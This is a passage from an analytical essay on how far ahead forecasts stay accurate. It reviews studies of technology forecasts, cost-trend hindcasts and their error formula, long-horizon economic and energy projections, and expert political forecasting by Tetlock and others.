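The average error triples, but the 30% rule gives the same score at every lead time. An actual forecast from the study shows the same effect. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The share reached about 55% in 1985, five years early. The forecast failed because the rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years. At a lead time of 17 years, a five-year error would have passed.

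This may not have happened in Mullins's data. Mullins plotted the errors in years against lead time and saw no trend, but only events that happened have an error in years. If those errors had stayed the same size while the window tripled, and the same share of predicted events had happened at every lead time, the success rate should have risen with lead time. The rate stayed flat, so probably either the errors grew or fewer of the distant events happened, although the short and long forecasts came from different documents.

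According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues also used the 30% rule, so the widening window doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. The long-range forecasts that Fye and colleagues scored did much worse despite having wider windows, which makes their result more striking.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Mullins's study included no forecasts for less than ten years ahead and so could not have shown a drop in accuracy before then. But they still conflict beyond ten years, where 35% of the forecasts in Mullins's study were right, compared with 14% in the other. The mix of subjects doesn't explain this gap, because 37% of the technology forecasts in Mullins's study were right.

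The choice of documents is a more likely explanation. Muehlhauser picked documents whose authors seemed to have put substantial effort into forecasting and to know how difficult it was. Two of them came from NASA, which got 34 of its 65 verified forecasts right. If all 65 were among the study's 128 technology forecasts, the others were right only 21% of the time, which is much closer to 14%. NASA also had some control over whether its forecasts came true, such as one about which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985.

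Accuracy varies much more between documents than between lead times. Among documents with at least 15 verified forecasts, the share of forecasts that were correct ranges from 18% for a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, to 68% for NASA's *Outlook for Space*. Moving one or two such documents from one lead-time group to another could easily create or remove a decline in accuracy at longer lead times.

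### Which methods and subjects did best

Mullins also compared forecasting methods. The last column below shows how many of the predicted events happened, regardless of date, and leaves out twelve forecasts with very large errors.

| Method | Forecasts | Right by 30% rule | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 67% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 69% |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 59% |
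| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 33% |

Each result depends heavily on one document, so the results don't firmly show that quantitative methods forecast better than experts. *Outlook for Space* supplied 28 of the 80 forecasts from quantitative trends, and 19 of those were right. Of the other 52, 37% were right, about the same as for forecasts from models.

All but one of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, in which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer made early use of the Delphi method. The experts estimated when various developments would happen, and Gordon and Helmer published a range of dates covering the middle half of the estimates for each. Such a range shows how closely the experts agreed, but under Mullins's rules the event had to fall inside it for the forecast to count as correct.

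The graders also seem to have misunderstood some of the predictions they marked as failures. The study predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon. The graders noted that the bazooka had appeared in 1942 and recorded an error of 42 years. The experts obviously knew about bazookas, so they probably meant something else. They also predicted "general immunizations" against viral and bacterial diseases by 2000. The graders pointed out that vaccines against individual diseases had existed since the early 1900s, but the experts may have meant a single treatment that would protect against many diseases. Even so, only a third of the predicted events happened, so Gordon and Helmer's record would probably be poor under most grading rules.

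Fye and colleagues had found that experts were best at predicting *whether* something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting *when*. Mullins's data don't support the first finding, because the events experts predicted were the least likely to happen. The data do fit the second, since among events that did happen, forecasts from quantitative trends were off by an average of 5.4 years and expert forecasts by 10.

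Accuracy varied by subject, from 18% for economic forecasts to 41% for population forecasts. Over half of the economic forecasts came from games and scenarios, so the forecasting method may partly explain their low accuracy.

In three of the studies, computing was easier to forecast than other technologies. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti report average scores of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest. The pattern was different in the Japanese surveys, where NISTEP reports that forecasts of technologies for the environment, safety and health came true most often, and forecasts of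 those for transport and energy least often.

Albright's explanation is that computers and communication were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could rely on the trend continuing. This is plausible, but equal optimism about every field could produce the same result. Nearly every item on Kahn and Wiener's list is a prediction that something new will arrive, and forecasters who are equally optimistic about every field will be right most often where progress is fastest. Kahn and Wiener put human hibernation on the same "very likely" list as business computers, which doesn't suggest that they knew which field would do better. A list that also named innovations they did *not* expect in each field would help separate the two explanations.

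### The "uninformed guess" and the missing forecasts

As a baseline, Mullins used an "uninformed guess". The guesser picks a year between one and 36 years ahead, and the event is equally likely to happen in any of the next 59 years. A ten-year forecast passes if the event happens within three years of the predicted year. That window covers seven of the 59 years, so a guess has a 12% chance of passing. The chance rises to 22% at twenty years and 32% at thirty, and averages 21% over all 36 years.

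Mullins compared every group of forecasts with that average. Because the window widens, it makes more sense to compare each group with a guess at the same lead time. The next table does this, assuming that lead times are evenly spread within each group. The last column shows the gap between the forecasts and the guess, divided by the gap between perfect forecasts and the guess, which is similar to the skill score used with Brier scores.

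| Lead time | Forecasts | Right | Guess | Improvement on the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% | 0.25 |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 17% | 0.19 |
| Over 20 years | 260 | 36% | 31% | 0.08 |

Accuracy that looked flat now falls by about two-thirds, but the size of the fall is uncertain because it depends on how far ahead the long-range forecasts were. If most were for 21 years ahead, the guess would be right 23% of the time and the last figure would be 0.17. If they were mostly for 30 years or more, the last figure would be about 0.06 or lower.

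These figures are only as good as the guess used as a baseline, and Muehlhauser, in work published by Open Philanthropy, finds the baselines in both this study and the one by Fye and colleagues unconvincing. A random date can't serve as a baseline for many of the forecasts because they aren't about when something will first happen. One was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and another was that the world would have fewer than seven billion people that year. A sensible baseline would be "no change" for the first and a continuation of the population trend for the second.

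The guess is also a flawed baseline. The 59 years are the sum of the longest lead time, 36 years, and the largest error that Mullins kept, 23 years, so larger forecasting errors make the baseline easier to beat. If Mullins had kept the 42-year error for the bazooka, the guess would be right about 16% of the time instead of 21%. The average also includes guesses one to nine years ahead, although the study had no forecasts that short. Without those guesses, the average would be about 25%.

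On the other hand, the guess assumes that every event eventually happens. Only 236 of the 423 events in the statistical analysis had happened by the time of the study. If some of the others never happen, the guess sets too high a standard for the forecasts.

Mullins's conclusion that all the methods did better than a guess doesn't follow from the tests, which checked whether each method was clearly *worse* than a guess. A small sample can fail to show that a method is worse even when it is. The expert forecasts in the analysis were right 17% of the time, compared with 21% for the guess.

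The researchers left 43% of the 761 forecasts unverified, either because they ran out of time or because they could not find good enough evidence. The share of all the forecasts that were right is therefore between 20%, if every unverified forecast was wrong, and 63%, if every one was right. The true figure is probably nearer the middle, but the unverified forecasts may well differ from the rest. Population forecasts are easy to check against official statistics, whereas an invention that never appeared may leave little evidence. If half the unverified forecasts were for more than twenty years ahead, and 15% of those were right, the success rate beyond twenty years would fall from 36% to 28%.

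### Whether any of these studies finds a horizon

None of the scored collections shows an unpredictability horizon. The study by Fye and colleagues comes closest, with a sharp drop in success after ten years. By Mullins's method, random guesses about events 11 to 20 years ahead would be right about 17% of the time, so the study's 14% success rate over that range suggests no skill. That would put the horizon at around ten years. But forecasts in Mullins's collection still beat random guessing beyond twenty years, and random guessing is a poor baseline for both collections.

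The high scores don't refute a twenty-year horizon either. The forecasts in Kott and Perconti's collection all look at least twenty years ahead, but nobody has worked out how well a simple forecasting method would have done on the same 81 questions. Someone who predicted that prototypes existing in 1996 would work by 2020 might have scored well too.

Researchers should be able to learn more from the forecasts that Mullins collected. The study comes with spreadsheets that list each graded forecast and the evidence for its grade, and Muehlhauser suggests that others could grade the forecasts by different methods. They could allow the same margin of error, in years, at every lead time and set aside the forecasts that aren't about timing.

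## How error grows when a measured trend is extended

Most of the forecasts discussed so far came from one-off lists, often with vague dates and no good baseline. Yearly cost figures avoid these problems. A researcher can apply one simple rule to a technology's past costs, starting from any year, and measure each forecast's error. With enough of these errors, the researcher can work out a formula for how they grow with lead time.

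Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they chose a past year, used only the latest six years of costs available then, and forecast later costs by assuming that the average yearly change would continue. They then compared these forecasts, called hindcasts, with the actual costs. Repeating this from every possible year gave 8,212 hindcasts, of which 6,391 were for twenty years ahead or less.

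### Where the error comes from

Farmer and Lafond worked with the logarithm of cost, so that a fall from $100 to $50 counts the same as a fall from $2 to $1. In their simplest model, each year's change in log cost is a constant drift plus a random shock with standard deviation K. If K is 0.1, costs typically end the year about 10% above or below where the drift alone would have put them. The shocks are permanent, so the cost continues from its new level and doesn't return to the old trend line.

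A forecaster looking τ years ahead takes today's log cost and adds τ times the estimated drift. This can go wrong in two ways:

- Shocks accumulate. Each has a variance of K², and if they are independent, τ of them have a total variance of τK².
- The estimated drift is wrong. It is an average of m past changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m.

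Past shocks cause the error in the drift, and future shocks cause the rest. Since the two are independent, their variances add up:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.1 and the forecaster has ten yearly changes to work from. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2, so the standard deviation is 0.45. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of 2.4 once we convert back from logarithms. If the forecast is $100, the band runs from about $42 to $240. Thirty years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (30 + 90) = 1.2 and the factor is 8.6, so the band around a $100 forecast runs from $12 to $860.

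Three-quarters of the variance at thirty years comes from not knowing the true drift, so a longer record would narrow the bands a lot. But even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would face a factor of 2.9. These figures also apply only if the forecaster knows K. Estimating K from the same ten changes widens the bands to factors of about 2.8 and 12.

Real shocks are somewhat correlated from year to year, because a shortage that raises costs this year often keeps raising them next year. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous year's. When θ is positive, shocks cancel each other out less, and errors grow faster. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) show that this correlation multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) when lead times are long and data are plentiful.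 With θ at 0.63, the value that best matched Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, the factor is 1.9.

The table applies their full formula to the same example.

| Lead time | 95% band, independent shocks | 95% band, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 years | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 years | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 20 years | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 years | 8.6 | 18 |

### Where the horizon falls

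The error grows smoothly, so the formula doesn't determine where foresight ends, and someone has to decide how much error is too much. With independent shocks, the horizon in this example is about 7 years if the tolerable error is a factor of 2 either way, 13 years for a factor of 3, 21 years for a factor of 5, and 32 years for a factor of 10.

The horizon varies widely between technologies. When the trend is estimated from ten yearly changes, the band for transistors (K = 0.24) reaches a factor of 2.4 in less than three years, while the formula gives about sixty years for geothermal electricity (K = 0.022). Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were generally noisier.

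A horizon can also mean the point where a forecast stops beating a baseline. If the baseline is "no change" in cost, its average squared error is K²τ + drift² × τ², while the error from extending the trend is K²τ + (K²/m) × τ². Only the coefficients of τ² differ, so extending the trend is more accurate at every lead time if drift² is greater than K²/m, and at none otherwise. In the example, it is more accurate if costs change by more than about 3% a year. If costs fall by 10% a year, the trend forecast's skill compared with "no change" rises from 0.45 at one year to 0.82 at ten and 0.87 at thirty.

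The forecast therefore becomes less accurate at longer lead times, but its advantage over assuming no change grows. While the trend lasts, this method has no horizon against that baseline. Forecasters with noisy data and a slow trend may still do better to assume no change. Primary aluminum became only about 2% cheaper each year, with yearly noise of 8%, so forecasters would need around fifteen years of data before extending the trend was worthwhile.

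### How well the formula matched the data

With independent shocks, the formula predicted roughly how errors would grow, but the actual squared errors were about twice as large. With θ at 0.63, the predictions matched the actual errors well at lead times from one to twenty years. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to produce this match, however, which makes it weaker evidence for the model. When they estimated θ from the cost records themselves, it averaged about 0.25, which fit clearly worse. The higher value may be compensating for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time. The match is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the value of θ, because adjusting a single number would not usually make a wrong shape fit at twenty lead times.

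When the number of past changes used for each forecast rose from 4 to 16, errors fell about as much as the formula predicts. If trends had often changed direction, the older data would have misled the forecasts, so this is good evidence that most of the trends were fairly stable.

The 6,391 hindcasts provide little independent evidence about long-range forecasts, because many of them overlap and only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one twenty-year hindcast. Judging by the lengths of the records, 54 of the 121 hindcasts at that lead time are for milk. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight made no qualitative difference. They found signs that costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast at lead times beyond eleven years.

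Lafond and colleagues tested experience curves, which assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. They ran hindcasts for 51 technologies and gave the method the actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly better than those made by extending the cost trend over time. Total production had mostly grown at a steady rate, so the figures added little information beyond the date.

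### What the cost records leave out

The formula assumes that the drift never changes. Some trends in the data did break, and the measured errors reflect those breaks, but the data may contain unusually few breaks. Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and most of their records come from a book published in 1972. Those records therefore end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which made many chemicals more expensive to produce.

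The selection of technologies is also a problem. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. They judged improvement from the complete records, but someone in 1970 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. Dropping these technologies may have little effect on the error formula, which doesn't require costs to fall. But it makes extending a trend look more rewarding than it would have been for someone choosing among technologies at the time.

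Even the original 66 were not a representative sample. They came mostly from published studies, and a technology that fails early rarely leaves twenty years of cost data. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same records, acknowledge that their data probably have "a strong sample bias".

Technologies that nobody has invented yet have no record to extend. Very new ones have short records, which is also a problem when extending trends in AI capability. If the record in the example had only five yearly changes, the thirty-year band would widen from a factor of 8.6 to about 17.

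### Economic forecasts up to fifty years ahead

Economic records are longer and come from many countries. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six statistical methods on 136 series covering about 150 years each. They began with the first 48 years of each series, forecast its average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. Each method gave a band meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time, and a band that does so is called calibrated.

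The table shows the median, across series, of how often the bands contained the outcome. The first three rows cover growth in output per person, productivity, money and population, along with inflation and stock returns. The last row covers interest rates, exchange rates and investment as a share of output, which move more slowly.

| Forecast | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and inflation: return gradually to the average | 70% | 66% | 54% |
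| Growth and inflation: past average, years independent | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Growth and inflation: latest value continues | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Interest rates etc.: latest value continues | 70% | 72% | 78% |

Lunsford and West conclude that reasonably calibrated bands are available for 10 and 25 years ahead, but not for 50. The 50-year result is weak evidence of a limit, since each series contains at most two non-overlapping 50-year periods.

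Forecasting that growth will equal its past average is the same as extending a trend in the level of output, so the method in the second row is close to Farmer and Lafond's model with independent shocks. Like that model, it produces bands that are too narrow. At ten years it did about as well as the better methods for output, productivity and stock returns, where one year's value does little to predict the next. It did worse where high or low values persist, as with inflation.

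Forecasts could be well calibrated and still contain little information. For growth and inflation, the best-calibrated methods gave central forecasts about as accurate as the past average, even at ten years, so they had reached their horizon by then if the past average is the baseline. For interest rates and the other slow-moving series, forecasting that the latest value would persist was clearly more accurate than using the past average at ten years but slightly less accurate at 25, so the horizon for this method lies somewhere between the two. All six methods used only the past values of the series they were forecasting, and another method might have a longer horizon.

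### Calibrated but too wide to use

A forecaster can make a band contain the outcome more often by widening it. For interest rates and the other slow-moving series, the 25-year bands in the last row were typically 6.5 times as wide as those based on the past average with independent years. They needed to be much wider, because the narrow bands contained the outcome only 9% of the time. But a band that accurately reflects the uncertainty can still be so wide that it gives a planner very little useful information.

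Lunsford and West scored each forecast band by adding its width to a penalty for each outcome outside it. The penalty is 6.25 times the distance by which the band missed, and lower scores are better. For growth and inflation at 25 years, bands that assumed the latest value would continue almost always contained the outcome, but they typically scored five times worse than bands based on the past average.

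How useful a forecast is depends on the question. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels from 2013, when it was 82 cents per watt. Their figures imply a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% band from 2 cents to $1.13. That band is too wide for a manufacturer planning a factory. But the forecast gave only about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, which is useful to someone deciding whether solar power deserves support. Prices have since fallen faster than the central forecast.

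### Official energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes projections from a detailed model of the energy system, along with high and low scenarios. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) covers 18 quantities in the editions from 2003 to 2014, at lead times of up to twelve years. For 10 of the 18, a forecast of no change was more accurate than the EIA's main projection. Kaack and colleagues attribute this to changes in trend during that decade that happened to favor the no-change forecast, such as electricity sales leveling off, so it may not happen again. The main projection assumes that current laws stay in force, so it isn't quite the agency's best guess.

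The range between the EIA's highest and lowest scenarios was too narrow, containing on average only 14% of the actual values. The EIA doesn't attach probabilities to its scenarios, but anyone who took that range to cover the likely outcomes would have been badly overconfident. Kaack and colleagues got better results for nearly all the quantities by drawing a bell curve around the main projection, with a width based on the EIA's past errors. Shifting the projections to correct for past bias usually made them worse, because the bias changed over time.

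Several of the largest errors came from changes in trends. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes how shale drilling raised gas production starting in about 2008, in some years above even the level projected in the scenario with abundant supply. Wind and solar power also grew faster than projected. Total energy use has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s, although the EIA projected growth in edition after edition. Electricity prices stayed fairly close to the projections, partly because cheaper gas offset other costs that the EIA had expected to rise.

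It is hard to tell how much of this error came from the model itself. Lady (2010), in *Evaluating long term forecasts*, explains that the obvious test is to rerun the old model with the correct assumptions, but agencies generally don't keep the software and hardware working for decades. Lady proposes instead running the model many times while it still works, varying the important assumptions, and recording how the projections change. Researchers can later use those results to estimate how much of an error came from, say, a wrong assumption about economic growth.

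## How far ahead experts foresee politics and society

Many political questions have no series of past figures to extend, so forecasters have to rely on expert judgment. The best-known claim about how far ahead experts can predict comes from *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. They wrote that in Tetlock's research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". The decline Tetlock measured was fairly small, although the quotation can be read as saying that experts know almost nothing about events more than five years away.

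### The research behind the five-year claim

Tetlock ran the Expert Political Judgment project for almost twenty years and published the results in a 2005 book of the same name. About 280 anonymous volunteers made around 28,000 forecasts. Cato Unbound, an online magazine, describes the volunteers as economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists.

Each volunteer forecast events in two countries inside their field and two outside it. A typical question offered three outcomes, and the volunteer divided ten points among them. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Other questions were about elections, defense spending and ethnic violence.

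Tetlock usually asked about the same subject at two lead times, such as the next election and the one after it. He classed forecasts for one or two years ahead as short-term and longer ones as long-term. Some questions were about ten or 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by 2005, as Muehlhauser notes in his review for Open Philanthropy. The long-term results therefore mostly cover three to five years. Tetlock and Gardner wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence of political foresight ten years out, but hardly anyone had tested it by then.

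The first two columns of scores below are Tetlock's, as Muehlhauser reports them in his notes for Open Philanthropy. Lower calibration scores and higher discrimination scores are better.

| Forecasts | Calibration score | Discrimination score | Skill against base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their field, 1–2 years | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.02 |
| In their field, mostly 3–5 years | 0.026 | 0.021 | −0.03 |
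| Outside their field, 1–2 years | 0.024 | 0.023 | −0.01 |
| Outside their field, mostly 3–5 years | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.01 |

Experts forecasting in their own field captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13% at long range, so their discrimination fell by about a fifth. Muehlhauser had expected a larger drop, given how people describe the result. Discrimination would reach zero about 13 years out if it kept falling in a straight line, but it would never quite get there if experts lost a fifth of what remained every few years. Two data points are too few to tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

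The last column gives a less flattering picture. A Brier score equals the variation in the outcomes plus the calibration score minus the discrimination score, so:

skill = (discrimination score − calibration score) ÷ variation in outcomes

Tetlock's conversion of discrimination scores into percentages implies a variation of about 0.17, which would mean the experts had almost no skill even one or two years ahead. They knew something about which events were more likely, but their probabilities were typically off by about 15 percentage points, which cancelled the benefit. The horizon is therefore beyond five years if we judge the forecasts by discrimination, but two years or less if we judge them by skill. This fits the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, which reports that the forecasters usually lost to simple extrapolation.

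The choice of questions also affected the result. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock left out many political questions that experts could have answered, because the answers seemed obvious. If he had included more of these, the experts would have beaten random guessing by more at every lead time.

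### Nuclear weapons and borders up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock returned to the project's long-range forecasts once the 25-year ones had come due. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back this up with a test explosion, and of which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

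Thirteen people answered the nuclear questions in 1988, and 34 answered both the nuclear and border questions in 1997. For each country, participants gave the probability of a change within five, ten and 25 years. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly and left out countries such as Iceland that were very unlikely to build a bomb. They compared specialists with the other participants, who were highly educated but had not worked on the subject. There were 15 specialists in nuclear proliferation, counting both years, and nine in border disputes.

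By 2022, India, Pakistan and North Korea had become declared nuclear powers. The researchers had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so the three countries account for five changes on 42 questions. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change. The table shows skill, calculated from the published Brier scores, relative to always stating the base rate for that subject and lead time.

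| Lead time | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | unclear | unclear | 0.33 |
| 10 years | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 25 years | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The five-year nuclear results are unclear because they depend on a single event, Pakistan's tests in 1998, and the published scores are rounded. The specialists did much better than the others on nuclear weapons at the longer lead times. On borders, being a specialist made no difference, and skill fell by about two-thirds between the ten-year and 25-year forecasts.

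Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured discrimination separately in a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024). Discrimination here is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a change that happened than to one that didn't, so pure guessing scores 0.5. For nuclear specialists, it fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25 years. It fell from 0.93 to 0.89 for the other participants, and from 0.86 to 0.75 on borders.

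The specialists were better at identifying both the countries that would become nuclear powers and those that would not. At 25 years they gave North Korea an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from the others, and they gave Saudi Arabia 6%, compared with 14%. They did slightly worse on Iran, which had not tested a weapon by 2022. They gave it 52%, a little more than the others did.

### How strong the 25-year result is

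The base rate is a weak baseline for the nuclear questions, because it gives Sweden the same probability as Pakistan. A crude rule would have done better. Twelve of the 42 questions were about countries with an undeclared nuclear capability (India and Israel) or countries that Tetlock and colleagues name as examples of those with an active weapons program (Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya). In five of those 12 cases, the country became a declared nuclear power within 25 years. None did in the other 30 cases. A rule that assigned a probability of 42% to each of the 12 and zero to the rest would have had a Brier score of about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for the specialists and 0.08 for the other forecasters.

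Measured against this rule, the specialists' skill falls from 0.50 to roughly 0.25, and the others have none. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody could have known in advance that 42% was the right number. But it suggests that much of what looked like foresight came from knowing which countries were trying to build a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues themselves think the experts' forecasts might be predictable from the answers to a handful of questions, such as whether a country has a weapons program and whether it feels its survival is at risk.

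The 25-year forecasts also test shorter lead times than they seem to, because they cover the whole period and not just its end. Four of the five nuclear changes happened within ten years of the forecast, as did five of the nine border changes. The nuclear exception was North Korea's test in 2006, 18 years after the 1988 forecasts. A person who foresaw in 1997 that Pakistan would test a bomb in 1998 gets credit at all three lead times. To isolate long-range foresight, researchers could exclude the countries that changed in the first ten years and check whether forecasters gave higher probabilities to those that changed later.

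Even the short list of nuclear changes overstates the evidence, because Pakistan tested its weapons about two weeks after India did. The statistical tests treat the 126 combinations of country, year and lead time as separate, although most countries appear six times. The specialists' advantage may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these limits, describing their study as a proof of concept and saying that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero.

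The researchers also checked how far the result depended on luck. If Iran had built a bomb by 2022, the specialists would have kept their lead, because they had given Iran a high probability. They would have kept a smaller lead if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance of a nuclear war within ten years, compared with 13% from the others. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out in that time.

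To estimate how accurate forecasts are beyond 25 years, Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and extended them. The curves suggest that shortly after the fifty-year mark, border forecasts will become no better than always answering 50%. But that is a very weak baseline for something that happens less than a quarter of the time. If skill is measured against the base rate instead, a straight line through the ten- and 25-year results in the table reaches zero after about 32 years, though this is only a rough guess from two points.

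According to the 2005 book, all the project's forecasts would come due by 2026. No study seems to have scored the remaining forecasts yet, and the publication list in Tetlock's *Vita*, which runs to March 2026, has no title describing one. The project also collected forecasts of carbon dioxide emissions per person in 25 countries over 25 years, and of famines, epidemics and refugee flows. The emissions forecasts would be especially useful to score, because researchers could compare them with a simple extension of each country's trend.

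### What the Good Judgment Project can and cannot show

Tetlock's better-known later work, the Good Judgment Project, covers much shorter periods. The project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Its best participants became known as superforecasters.

Muehlhauser's notes for Open Philanthropy include a graph of discrimination from one of the project's unpublished reports. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance, while superforecasters did substantially better. The superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods.

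The graph is weak evidence about forecasts decades ahead, though. Superforecasters' accuracy stays flat between four months and a year, but it has to fall at some longer range unless they can see centuries ahead, and the graph doesn't show where. Most of the project's forecasts were for only one to six months ahead, so the results at 375 days probably come from a small and perhaps unusual set of questions.

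Improved accuracy near the closing date can also be misleading, because many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen *by* a certain date. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within a year, and the risk is the same every month. If it hasn't happened after eleven months, the chance that it will happen before the deadline is only about 6%. Forecasters can then be much more confident, even though they are no better at foreseeing the next month than at the start. Some of the measured decline in accuracy at longer lead times may therefore reflect how much of the period is left.

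The results also depend on which questions the organizers asked. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. This excluded the easy cases that made up much of the nuclear study. The difference probably explains much of why ordinary forecasters were near chance one year ahead in the Good Judgment Project, while people with no special knowledge of nuclear proliferation scored 0.89 at 25 years in the nuclear study.

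### A tournament on attitudes and well-being

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the psychologist Igor Grossmann and many colleagues tested whether social scientists could predict changes in society over one year. The topics were life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, support for the main US parties, political polarization, and racial and gender bias.

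The organizers gave each team about three years of monthly data and asked it to forecast each of the next twelve months, starting in May 2020. In the first round, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. Six months later the organizers supplied new data and opened a second round, in which 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts.

On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as using the historical average, extending a straight line, or assuming that the latest value would persist with random changes. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the topic, included people from several disciplines, used simpler models or based their forecasts on past data. The teams chose their own methods, so these comparisons don't prove that switching to a simpler model would make a team more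 accurate.

For the average team, then, the horizon was less than a year when measured against these baselines. Even a fairly predictable topic can have a short horizon by this measure. A country's life satisfaction, for example, usually changes little from one year to the next, so a forecast of no change will often be close. To improve on it, the experts would have needed to foresee small movements in noisy monthly figures.

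The timing may also have hurt them, because the first round began early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, points out that a pandemic can upset forecasts on many topics at once, so the tournament's hundreds of forecasts are far from independent.

### Why society has no single horizon

These results don't support the idea that slower-changing things have longer horizons. Borders and nuclear status both change slowly, but forecasters lost skill much faster on borders. Life satisfaction also changes slowly, yet experts could not beat a simple rule even one year ahead. Slow change makes a forecast's errors smaller, but it also shrinks the errors of a baseline that assumes no change.

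Tetlock and colleagues discuss a better explanation, which the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested in a commentary on the 25-year study. He thinks events are easier to predict when their causes are more regular. A country needs certain materials, technical skills and motives to build a nuclear weapon, and specialists can check for them. Borders change for many reasons, so someone who understands secession in Canada may know little about Sudan. Treisman also expects expertise to help most when causes are moderately regular, because non-experts can also foresee the most regular outcomes and even experts can't foresee the most irregular ones.

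Treisman found that the effect of economic development on whether countries become democracies is easier to predict over long periods than over short ones. If he is right, forecasting skill on some questions rises with lead time, and the usual idea of a horizon doesn't apply to them.

The explanation is plausible, but so far Treisman and Tetlock have applied it only to results they already knew. Before anyone makes forecasts, researchers could ask people to rate how regular the causes are in many fields, then later check whether the ratings predict how fast forecasting skill declines. Tetlock and colleagues have raised the possibility of a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049, which could include such ratings.

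Some social forecasts can't be scored because they depend on a condition that never comes true. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, the political scientist Paul Poast discusses John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to instability. Mearsheimer had assumed that NATO would dissolve, but it expanded instead. Many people still count the prediction as a failure, since the major powers of Western and Central Europe have not gone back to war with one another. Popper allowed for conditional forecasts like this one, and they can be useful to governments.

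An average horizon for society would also require a fair sample of all the questions someone could ask about it, and nobody knows how to draw one. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that skeptics and optimists each nominate questions that are difficult for the other side and state beforehand what result would change their minds. For example, a skeptic might expect specialists to have no advantage beyond five years, while an optimist expects a modest one. This procedure would make it harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome result, but the average would still depend on which questions they nominated. Reporting a separate horizon for each subject would therefore be more informative.

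## Whether consequences are harder to foresee than the technologies

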